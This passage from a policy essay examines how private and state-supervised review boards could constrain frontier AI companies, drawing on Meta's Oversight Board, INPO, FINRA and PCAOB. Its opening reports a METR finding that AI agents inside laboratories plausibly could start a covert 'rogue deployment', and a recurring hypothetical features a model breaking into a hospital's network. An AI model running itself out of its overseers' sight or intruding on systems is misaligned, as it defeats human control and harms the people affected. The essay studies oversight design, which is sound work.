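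Access matters as much as funding. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and saw private information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge. This conclusion was unflattering to the companies, and outsiders could not have tested the models without their cooperation.

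Reviewers can have experience and access even if the company neither chooses nor pays them. The colleges that re-checked Gujarat's auditors knew how to measure pollution, and their type of certificate barred them from competing to audit the same plants. A pool of AI safety reviewers could hire former laboratory staff who had sold their shares, and member companies could agree in advance to admit whomever the pool assigned. A company could reject a reviewer for a documented security reason, but the pool would choose the replacement. The pool would have to pay nearly as much as the laboratories, or many of the best-qualified people would stay there.

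## What can a private board enforce without the state?

A private board can give orders only to people who have agreed to obey it. Suppose the board in the hospital example had refused to clear the model, and the company had released it anyway. The board would have only the powers in its founding documents and whatever pressure it could bring through publicity, customers or other companies. It could not impose a statutory fine or seize the company's computers.

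Those powers vary widely among existing bodies. The last body in the table is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), through which US utilities inspect one another's nuclear plants.

| Body | What it can order | Who must obey | What happens on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Oversight Board | Restoring or removing particular posts | Meta, under the Board's charter | The Board can publicise the refusal but cannot fine Meta |
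| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety measures, or a halt to a release | OpenAI's managers | The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, and two state attorneys general can sue |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Nothing directly; it elects and removes directors | Nobody, though some directors depend on it for their seats | It can replace three of seven directors by itself |
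| INPO | Changes at a nuclear plant | The utility that runs the plant | Other chief executives apply pressure, insurance costs more, and the federal regulator may step in |

### Meta's Oversight Board

Users can appeal to the Oversight Board once Meta has rejected their complaint about a post, and Meta can refer cases itself. The Board chooses which appeals to hear and takes very few. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published 12 decisions. It has since sped up. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of its members, puts the total at more than 200 decisions.

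Meta has to carry out an Oversight Board ruling on a post within seven days unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject. In January 2023 Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his opponents with violence in a speech on Facebook, and Meta left the video up as newsworthy. In June the Board ordered Meta to remove it and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but refused to suspend the accounts.

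Yoshino and Lemos write that the Board has made more than 300 recommendations and that Meta has adopted about 75% of them "either whole or in part". This is the Board's own count, and it gives equal weight to partial and full adoption and to minor and major recommendations. Meta presumably accepts recommendations more readily when they are easy to carry out. Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board* reports that Meta implemented 75%, without mentioning that some were adopted only in part, which makes the record look better than it is.

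The Board's money comes from a trust that Meta set up with $130 million in 2019. Meta cannot take back what it has paid in, but it can decide not to pay more, and no other company contributes. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years. In spring 2026 the newsletter Platformer reported that Meta was considering whether to stop funding the Board. According to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*, the Board announced on 28 May that it had secured another $13 million to operate through 2028. That is less than half of one year's funding under the earlier promise, so the Board will probably have to draw on savings or do less.

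Meta also controls the rules that the Board applies. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended the company's US fact-checking programme and loosened its restrictions on posts about subjects such as immigration and gender identity, without first consulting the Board. That April the Board rebuked Meta for acting "hastily", but could not reverse the change. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a statement (Oversight Board, 2026) about Meta's handling of elections and of the Instagram account of "No Kings", a protest movement against President Trump. Combs (2026) reports in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* that Meta blamed technical glitches for the removal of content, while critics complained of suppression.

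An AI review board with the same powers could correct individual mistakes but could not stop the company from lowering its standard for releasing models. It might also act too late. A founding member of the Oversight Board argues in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* that responding only after harm has occurred is too slow for AI. Meta can restore a post it wrongly removed, but a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. An AI board therefore needs binding power over release decisions and changes to the safety rules.

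### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee has the first of these powers. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* reports that the company reorganised the committee in 2024 and authorised it to stop a model's release over safety concerns. Its chair was Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. The other members were the technology entrepreneur Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. All four also sat on OpenAI's board of directors, and heise online questioned how such a committee could be independent.

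The committee gained some protection in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. OpenAI had begun as a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, could have opposed the plan. They agreed not to in return for several commitments. Cozen O'Connor's *CA And DE AGs Secure Safety And Oversight Commitments* (2025) and Delaware Public Media's *Delaware and California AGs to act as OpenAI's watchdogs as company restructures* (2025) describe the main ones:

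- The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has the sole right to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- The company puts public safety and security ahead of shareholders' interests.
- The committee belongs to the Foundation, and OpenAI must add two independent members, one of them a safety expert.
- OpenAI gives advance notice of major changes to its governance, and both attorneys general's offices monitor the company every quarter.

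Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would sue if she had to. Two public officials can act if OpenAI dismantles the committee, so it is not a purely private body. But the hospital could only ask those officials for help, because it has no right of its own to enforce the terms.

No public report describes the committee stopping a release in 2026. The committee may have forced changes or delays in private, but because it does not publish its decisions, outsiders cannot tell whether it quietly prevents bad releases or approves everything.

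Jesse Fried, a professor at Harvard Law School, doubts that OpenAI's new structure restrains its directors any better than the old one did. He points out that nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). A director who votes to halt a release for the Foundation may have to answer for the lost revenue at the company. Fried also thinks OpenAI could ask the attorneys general to relax the terms if those terms made it harder to sell shares to the public.

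He also worries that using a strong power may backfire. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that nearly 670 of about 700 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him but could not run the company without its staff.

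Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare this with Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker in 2000, it accepted an independent board that could protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 that board refused to renew the licence of the company's Israeli distributor. Unilever overrode the board in 2022 by giving the distributor permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls.

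Two cases cannot establish a general rule, and neither involved a decision to hold back a single product. Employees might accept a month's delay to fix a product much more readily than the loss of their chief executive. A review board is probably safer making regular use of a narrow power than using a drastic one once.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Trust has no power over releases, but it helps choose the directors who do. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that shareholders normally have the sole right to elect, remove and sue a company's directors, so directors have little reason to put the public's interests first. Anthropic gave five trustees a special share that lets them elect some of its directors. The share carries no right to profits, and the trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company.

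Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. The Trust elects three of the company's seven directors by itself, according to the Associated Press article in Boston 25 News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Other shareholders elect three more, and the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes for those seats. The Trust nominates the seventh director, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic is putting its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. The Trust therefore has less control than The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) suggests when it reports that the Trust elects four directors.

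Suppose all seven directors approve a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees can replace three directors, but even if the new ones vote against release, they will lose four to three. To block the release, the trustees must persuade one of the other directors or get the nominating committee to accept a different seventh director. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees also cannot dismiss the chief executive directly.

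*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the Trust, explains how the trustees themselves are held accountable. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors after consulting the company's directors and chief executive. They can ask for any information they reasonably need, although the company may withhold some of it, such as customers' confidential data. The company can enforce the trust agreement in court, and so can groups of stockholders who have owned enough shares for long enough, but the public cannot. If the trustees ignored a warning about the model that later broke into the hospital, the hospital could not use the agreement to make them act.

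Under the original terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Fried thinks this makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know that investors can remove them will avoid going too far. Yoshino and Lemos object that outsiders barely understand this power and cannot read the trust agreement. Both points are reasonable, but a trust that investors can abolish offers the least protection when safety would cost those investors the most money. It is unclear whether stockholders kept this power in the same form after the share listing.

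The Trust's public record consists mainly of appointments. In May 2025 it appointed Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to Anthropic's board, according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). By July 2026 its appointees held a majority of the board. Nobody has reported the Trust removing a director or changing a decision about a model.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train or deploy models without adequate safety measures. Its chief scientist said that commitments by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The published powers of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust include no veto over such a change, so the Trust could only have put pressure on the directors it elects.

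### What members can achieve by resigning

Members of a purely advisory board can still threaten to leave. Google's advisory council of 2019 is a poor test of that threat, because Google closed it before it met and no product was at stake in the dispute over its membership. Thousands of Google employees signed a petition against one of its eight members, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew.

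Resignations from Axon's ethics board in 2022 helped pause a plan to put drones carrying Tasers in schools. A majority of the board had recently voted against even a small police trial of the drones. Axon announced the schools plan after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers in Uvalde, Texas. It paused the project within days, after nine board members had decided to resign. The public had also criticized the plan intensely, so the resignations were not the only reason for the pause.

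Resignation works best if several well-known members leave together and explain why. A confidentiality agreement could stop them from explaining, so a board's founding documents should let departing members give their reasons without revealing dangerous details. The documents could also require a model's clearance to be suspended if a majority of the board resigns over it. That would be a more useful threat than bad publicity, and it would give the company a reason to settle the dispute before the members left.

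### How INPO made utilities listen

An industry-wide body can use companies' influence over one another. INPO is the best-known example, and the political scientist Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the position of the utilities after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, since a serious accident at one badly run plant could turn the public against all of them. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* reports that public support for nuclear energy fell from 69% in 1977 to 46% in 1979. The utilities founded INPO in December 1979.

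Its system has five parts:

1. Peer inspection. About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers from other utilities spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch the operators at work, interview staff and read maintenance records.
2. Confidential grades. INPO grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the grade or the report, partly so that staff will speak openly about problems.
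3. Pressure among chief executives. INPO reveals the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives. The head of a badly graded plant has to face people who understand the grade and whose own businesses may suffer from an accident there.
4. Insurance. The utilities own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and takes the grades into account when it sets premiums.
5. A public regulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine a utility or shut down its plant.

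Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why the fifth part matters. INPO criticised the plant for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told Philadelphia Electric that its reform plans were inadequate and shared this criticism with the rest of the industry. The company's chairman and president left early in 1988. INPO had found the management problem but could not force a solution until the regulator had closed the plant.

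American plants did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO probably contributed, but the NRC also tightened its rules and operators gained experience, so nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. The system also missed serious problems. Neither INPO nor the NRC caught the damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers found, in 2002, that acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

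The public mostly has to take INPO's work on trust. In *Critical Mass*, the court let the NRC keep INPO's reports secret, so people living near a plant cannot learn its grade. INPO answers to the utilities and, less formally, to the regulator.

Frontier AI has few of the conditions that gave INPO its influence:

| Condition | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator that can stop operations | The NRC licenses every plant | No federal agency licenses models |
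| Shared financial losses | Every reactor owner must help pay for a major accident at any plant | Each company bears its own losses |
| Insurance tied to inspections | An industry insurer uses INPO's grades | No comparable industry insurer |
| Limited rivalry | Most utilities had regional monopolies in 1979 | Companies compete directly for customers and researchers |
| Full membership | Every utility with a nuclear plant joined | SAFA's first evaluations would probably leave out Meta and many open-source developers |
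| A shared reputation | One accident damaged the whole industry | Partly present, though a rival may gain customers from a competitor's failure |

The utilities' lack of rivalry may be the hardest condition to reproduce. A utility in Ohio lost little by showing its control room to an engineer from Georgia, but OpenAI would risk a great deal by showing its training methods to an engineer from Google. Outside assessors could do the inspections instead and report each company's grade to the chief executives of all the members. That would keep some of the peer pressure without revealing training methods to rivals.

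The lack of a regulator is a more serious problem. Akhil Bhardwaj, the management scholar who wrote the Live Science article, sees INPO as a model for AI but argues that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. Rees's evidence supports him. SAFA could copy INPO's inspections and its meetings of chief executives, but a company with a bad grade would know that nobody could shut it down.

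### Contracts and expulsion

A private body can also make a company's promises legally binding. In the hospital example, the company could sign a contract not to release a model without the board's clearance. If it broke the contract, the board could sue.

The board would need to act quickly, because a court cannot undo a release. The contract should let the board ask a judge or arbitrator to block the release until the dispute is resolved. Money is a weaker remedy, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a sum meant only to punish a breach, and a review board loses little money of its own when a company ignores it. The company could instead deposit a large sum with a third party, which would use it to compensate people harmed by a model the board had not cleared. The parties would still have to justify the amount as a reasonable estimate of the harm.

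An industry body can expel a member or withdraw its certificate, but this hurts the member only if someone outside the body treats membership as important. A utility that left INPO would have trouble getting insurance. An AI company that left SAFA would lose little unless insurers, large customers or government buyers insisted on membership. Expulsion also ends the body's authority over the company it was most worried about, so suspension with a deadline for fixing the problems is usually a better first step.

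### The case against TRUSTe

Consumer-protection law can punish a private reviewer that misleads the public about its own work. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Websites displayed its seal to show that they met its standards. TRUSTe told the public that it rechecked every certified company each year, but between 2006 and January 2013 it failed to do so more than 1,000 times.

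Federal law bans deceptive business practices, and the FTC argued that TRUSTe had made a false claim that mattered to consumers. The FTC did not have to prove that any website had misused personal data. It also objected that TRUSTe had let websites keep describing it as a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, stop making such claims, and give the FTC more information about its programme for children's websites. The settlement became final in 2015, and breaking it could lead to further penalties.

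An AI review board could face the same kind of case. Suppose its website promises that it retests every cleared model after 30 days, but it never retested the one that broke into the hospital's network. The FTC could act on that false statement even if the board's original decision was reasonable. If the website promised only "rigorous review", the case would be much harder. Consumer-protection law therefore gives a cautious board a reason to promise less. Founders can counter this by writing specific duties into the charter and publishing it.

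This route is also slow. In the TRUSTe case, the failures began eight years before the FTC acted. By 2006 the economist Benjamin Edelman had found that certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones, probably because dubious sites had more reason to buy a seal. The hospital could not sue under the federal law, because only the FTC can enforce it.

Non-profit boards raise a further difficulty because the federal law mainly covers organisations that work for their own profit or their members'. In 1999 the Supreme Court held that the FTC could act against the California Dental Association, a non-profit, because it provided substantial economic benefits to its member dentists. The FTC could probably use that reasoning against a body like SAFA, but it would have more trouble acting against a charitable assessor with no member companies.

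State law may cover some of what a private board cannot enforce. California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI is based partly on alleged false promises. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta calls the company's statements about safety deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state is suing under its unfair-competition law and public nuisance law, and seeks $2,500 per defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct.

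The OpenAI Foundation, which includes the Safety and Security Committee, is also a defendant. No court has ruled on the claims. The fines may be small for a company of OpenAI's size, depending on how the court counts violations. The order the state wants could matter more. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that the order would require OpenAI to test and develop its models safely. A judge could punish the company for disobeying it, which no private board can do.

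### The antitrust limit

A private board run by several competitors faces another legal problem. The more power it has over companies, the more easily its founders can use it against a rival.

The Supreme Court dealt with such a case in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). The society, a non-profit, wrote a boiler safety code that most states had adopted into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel, a small competitor, sold a version with a time delay.

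In 1971 a vice-president of McDonnell & Miller, who sat on the society's boiler subcommittee, had his company ask the society whether a time delay was acceptable. The society passed the question to the subcommittee's chairman, who had helped draft it. He prepared a reply suggesting that devices with a time delay were unsafe, and the society sent it out on its letterhead. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

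The society argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it, but the Court held it liable, by six votes to three, because the volunteers had appeared to speak with its authority. The majority reasoned that the society was best placed to prevent such abuse and that liability would encourage it to do so. Antitrust law allows victims to claim three times their losses.

SAFA could easily face a similar dispute. Suppose a developer of open models asks whether its safeguards meet SAFA's standard, and an engineer on loan from Google writes the answer. If the answer is wrong and the developer loses customers, SAFA could be liable even if its directors didn't know about the answer. SAFA should therefore keep employees of competing companies out of decisions about a developer's model, publish its interpretations, and let the developer appeal.

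Good intentions are not a complete defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition, after an engineers' association argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. For AI companies, an agreement to delay their models would probably carry the most legal risk, since it would limit what customers can buy. Sharing test methods or reports of dangerous incidents is much easier to defend.

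Such cases explain why Dario Amodei wants an antitrust waiver for safety standards, and *Hydrolevel* shows why rivals distrust the idea. Bhardwaj supports industry-led oversight but accepts that companies may use the language of safety to protect their position or slow rivals.

A 2004 federal law already lets a standards body reduce its liability from triple to actual damages if it notifies the government of its work and follows procedures that provide for openness, a balance of interests, due process and appeals. The law does not protect the companies that take part, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could face triple damages even if SAFA did not.

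## What changes when the state designates or supervises a private board?

A company can ignore a private board because nobody forces it to join or stay. A legislature can change that by making membership compulsory, which turns the board into something close to a regulator. A public agency then has to supervise the board's rules and penalties, because the US Constitution does not let private bodies govern an industry alone. Membership has been compulsory for American stockbrokers since 1983. A legislature can instead choose designation, in which an agency vouches for a private body's competence without giving it power over anyone, as California did for AI in September 2026.

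### How the SEC supervises FINRA

Two older self-regulatory bodies formed FINRA, a private non-profit company, in 2007. A firm that sells securities to the public usually has to join, because federal law requires it to belong to a registered association and FINRA is the only general one. Expulsion therefore puts most firms out of business.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) controls what FINRA can demand of these captive members. A new rule goes through several steps:

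1. FINRA's board approves a draft, often after asking for comments.
2. FINRA files the draft with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments from anyone.
3. The SEC approves the rule if it is consistent with the securities laws, and otherwise rejects it. Fee changes and some minor rules take effect on filing, but the SEC can suspend them within 60 days.
4. The SEC can later delete or rewrite the rule on its own initiative.

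The SEC also reviews FINRA's disciplinary decisions. If FINRA accuses a firm of misconduct, a FINRA hearing officer and usually two people from the industry hear the case. The firm can appeal within FINRA and then to the SEC, which considers the facts and the law afresh. The SEC can cancel or reduce a penalty but cannot increase it, and the firm can challenge the SEC's decision in a federal appeals court. Most penalties don't take effect until the SEC has finished its review, but FINRA's rules have traditionally let an expulsion take effect at once.

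Public members must outnumber industry members on FINRA's board. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article by three technology policy specialists, describes a lingering worry about "composition drift". Public members can acquire conflicts of interest, and the board's priorities may then move away from the public's even though public members still outnumber industry members.

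FINRA remains a private body under SEC supervision. Neither FOIA nor the Sunshine Act covers it, so public access depends on narrower disclosure duties. The SEC publishes FINRA's proposed rules, the comments on them and its reasons for approving them. The law also requires FINRA to run a free database of brokers' disciplinary records. The SEC's inspection reports on FINRA are federal records, but FOIA's exemption for reports on financial institutions lets the SEC withhold them.

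If an agency supervised SAFA in this way, the hospital from the earlier example could comment on a draft testing standard and read the agency's reasons for accepting it. The hospital still could not demand SAFA's file on the model that broke into its network.

The Council on Foreign Relations article accepts FINRA as a reasonable starting point but notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset. An AI testing body would produce such information routinely and would become a target for foreign spies. The article also proposes that only non-industry money fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", while AI companies pay for shared testing equipment. FINRA, by contrast, uses its members' fees for both rule-writing and inspections.

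The supervisor needs expertise too, because an agency that cannot understand a private board's technical reasons will tend to approve whatever the board sends it. The SEC employs several thousand people and has overseen brokers since the 1930s, while CAISI, the most obvious federal supervisor for an AI body, is a small office by comparison.

### A board whose members the SEC appoints

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which gave the government more control over company auditors. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers and inspects audit firms, writes auditing standards, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies.

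| | FINRA | PCAOB |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Two private regulators merged | Congress created it |
| Choice of board | Member firms elect some industry members, and the board appoints most of the others | The SEC appoints all five members |
| Main source of money | Fees from the brokerage firms it regulates | A compulsory levy, mostly on companies that sell shares to the public |
| Approval of rules | SEC | SEC |
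| Review of penalties | SEC, then a federal appeals court | SEC, then a federal appeals court |
| Covered by FOIA? | No | No |

The levy solves part of the funding problem, because the audit firms the PCAOB inspects do not provide most of its budget and cannot reduce it by leaving. The SEC approves the budget each year.

The PCAOB is more closely tied to the state than FINRA, yet much of its work is secret. It publishes a report on each inspection but withholds any criticism of the firm's quality controls, which stays secret if the firm fixes the faults within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to fix them, and a similar rule might be useful for an AI company's monitoring system. But it also means a customer choosing an auditor cannot tell a firm that always had good controls from one that fixed bad ones under pressure.

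Public appointment did not remove conflicts of interest among the staff either. Between 2015 and 2017, PCAOB employees leaked confidential lists of planned inspections to KPMG, which had hired some of their former colleagues. At least one of the leakers hoped for a job there. KPMG used the lists to revise its paperwork on audits the board was about to inspect. In 2019, it paid the SEC $50 million to settle charges over this and cheating on training exams.

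The statute calls the PCAOB a private corporation, but both sides in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) agreed that it was part of the government for constitutional purposes. A small Nevada accounting firm had challenged the board after an unfavourable inspection. The SEC could remove PCAOB members only for serious faults, and the parties assumed that the president could remove SEC commissioners only for cause. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these two layers of protection left the president with too little control. It struck out the PCAOB members' protection and kept the rest of the system, so the SEC can now dismiss a member at will. The SEC dismissed the chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021.

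Congress would face the same choice with an AI board. If it created the board by statute and gave officials permanent authority to appoint most of the directors, courts would probably treat the board as part of the government, as the Supreme Court did with the passenger railway Amtrak in 1995. The directors would then have to be appointed as the Constitution requires, and Congress could give them only limited protection from dismissal. If the industry chose the directors, as it largely does at FINRA, the board could stay private, but courts would ask whether the government had given it too much power.

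### How much power can a private body receive?

The private nondelegation doctrine, which limits what government may hand to private bodies, comes mainly from *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936). A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the nation's coal and representatives of most of the miners set maximum working hours for all producers, and it heavily taxed any company that rejected the coal code. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers who set the terms competed with those who had to obey them.

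Congress tried again in 1937 with a law under which boards of coal producers only proposed minimum prices, and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the law because the producers worked under the commission's authority. Appeals courts later relied on similar reasoning to uphold the SEC's supervision of FINRA's predecessor.

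The cases since then mostly concern how much control the government must keep. In 2020 Congress let a private non-profit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission had to approve the rules if they were consistent with the statute, but it could not change them. In November 2022 the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit held that this gave the racing authority too much power. Within weeks Congress let the commission amend the rules, and the Fifth Circuit held in 2024 that this change fixed the problem.

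The same court then objected to the racing authority's enforcement powers, because the authority could investigate, search premises, bring charges and impose penalties, while the commission reviewed its decisions only afterwards. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits disagreed, because the commission could review penalties afresh and write rules that restrained the authority's investigators. The same enforcement system could therefore have been lawful in Ohio but not in Texas.

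The appeals court in Washington took a narrower view of a private body's enforcement power in *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024). FINRA had ordered Alpine, a brokerage firm, to stop certain practices, accused it of disobeying thousands of times, and begun a fast-track procedure to expel it. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before the SEC could review the case. The court held that Alpine was likely to win its claim that a private body cannot expel a firm in this way without prior government review. FINRA could continue the hearing, but it could not carry out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed it or Alpine had let the deadline for seeking review pass. The ruling was preliminary, and it did not forbid FINRA to investigate firms or propose penalties.

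In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court reaffirmed the 1940 approach. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) relies on a private company to estimate how much telephone carriers must pay into a fund for cheaper phone and internet service. Critics argued that the FCC simply adopted the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three because the company only advised the FCC, which made the final decisions. The FCC also appointed the company's directors, approved its budget and could revise its estimates.

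Three days later, the Court vacated the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' horse-racing rulings and told both courts to reconsider in light of its phone-fund decision. The Court did not decide whether later review is enough when a private body enforces rules. The phone-fund decision offers only limited guidance, because the private company in that case prepares figures and sends bills but does not prosecute anyone.

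SAFA's founders should worry more about a separate line of cases, which concerns due process. In 2008 Congress let Amtrak help set performance standards for freight railways, which share their tracks with it. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that Amtrak counted as part of the government, which defeated the private nondelegation claim. But in 2016 the appeals court in Washington struck down the scheme because giving a self-interested competitor regulatory power over its rivals violated due process. A law that let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set binding conditions for Meta would invite the same objection, even if a public agency took part.

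### What an AI body with coercive power would need

These rulings do not forbid a private board that can keep a model off the market, but they suggest how Congress should build one.

- A legal standard. Congress should define the danger that justifies blocking a model, so that the board applies a public policy instead of inventing one.
- Real power over the rules. The supervising agency should be able to amend or reject the board's testing standards. A right to approve or disapprove the whole package was not enough for the Fifth Circuit in 2022.
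- Review before serious penalties. If the board wants to exclude a company or block its model, the agency should decide before the order takes effect, since *Alpine* concerned exactly that kind of harm.
- Distance from competitors. *Hydrolevel* already gave SAFA an antitrust reason to keep rivals' employees out of decisions about a developer's model, and the 2016 Amtrak ruling adds a constitutional one. Those employees can still explain technical points in public or on the record.
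- Enough public staff. The agency needs people who can repeat some tests and reject a bad recommendation.

The requirement for prior review is a problem for AI because a week's delay may be dangerous. Suppose the board discovers that a company's model is breaking into hospital computer systems. If the board itself can order the company to switch the model off, the company will cite *Alpine*. If everyone waits for a full agency review, the model may break into more of them. The law could instead let the board send its evidence to the agency at once and let a public official order a ten-day halt the same day. This would use the board's expertise while making the official responsible for compelling the company to stop.

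If no company may release a model without the board's clearance, the board could block a model by doing nothing, and the agency would have no order to review. The law should therefore give the board a deadline, perhaps the 30 days before release that Hassabis suggested for testing, and let the company take the case to the agency if the board misses it.

State designation or supervision would not by itself make the board subject to public-records law. Close supervision helps a private body survive a constitutional challenge, and under a functional-equivalence test it would also strengthen the case for making the body disclose its records. But federal law has no such general test for bodies like FINRA, so Congress would have to write the openness duties into the statute.

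### What California's SB 813 does

California has chosen a much weaker form of state involvement. SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, creates the title of independent verification organisation (IVO) for auditors who have shown the state that they can assess an AI system's risks and choose suitable tests. The law is Chapter 179 of the 2026 statutes, and CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text.

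The state's Government Operations Agency, whose secretary the governor appoints, will award the title. By 1 January 2028 it must publish application requirements, criteria for choosing IVOs, and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the tests, measurements and methods they plan to use. The agency can act against an IVO for misleading statements in its application or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor records, incompetence or cybersecurity lapses.

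To assess an applicant's independence, the agency must consider whether it can reach its conclusions free from the control of the company under review, and whether it depends on that company for its operations or management. An IVO may charge the company market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This removes the most direct incentive to give a favorable report. But the company still chooses its reviewer, so an IVO that wants repeat business faces much the same pressure as the auditors of polluting factories in Gujarat did before the reforms.

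The agency must also consult working groups, which must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. They bring knowledge the state may lack. But the engineers would help write criteria for the organisations that later examine their employers. SB 813 also does not require the groups to meet in public. California's open-meeting law might cover them as advisory bodies, depending on how the agency sets them up.

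Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. If the first designation came in January 2028, the first report could arrive in 2029. The report covers the IVO's methods, changes in its governance or funding that are relevant to its independence, and changes to its application. It does not have to include what the IVO found at any company. An IVO may redact trade secrets and security details under the same conditions that SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI law, sets for developers.

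SB 813 contains no special exemption from the state's public-records law, so anyone could request an IVO's application from the agency, subject to that law's general exemptions. Usually only the IVO and its client would have the audit itself, so a request to the agency would not produce it.

SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". IVOs also have no power to order anything, which makes a private nondelegation challenge unlikely. In the hospital example, the company could have released its model without speaking to an IVO, or after receiving a report full of warnings.

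### What the legislature removed

The bill began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. McNerney replaced its contents a month later, and the private reviewer's role then shrank with each version. The dates below come from the list of amendments in LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026).

| Version | State body in charge | Effect of approval if someone sues the developer |
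|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The attorney general | A defence against liability |
| May 2025 | The attorney general | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless the injured person shows otherwise |
| January to mid-August 2026 | A new AI Standards and Safety Commission | No presumption |
| Final text | The Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |

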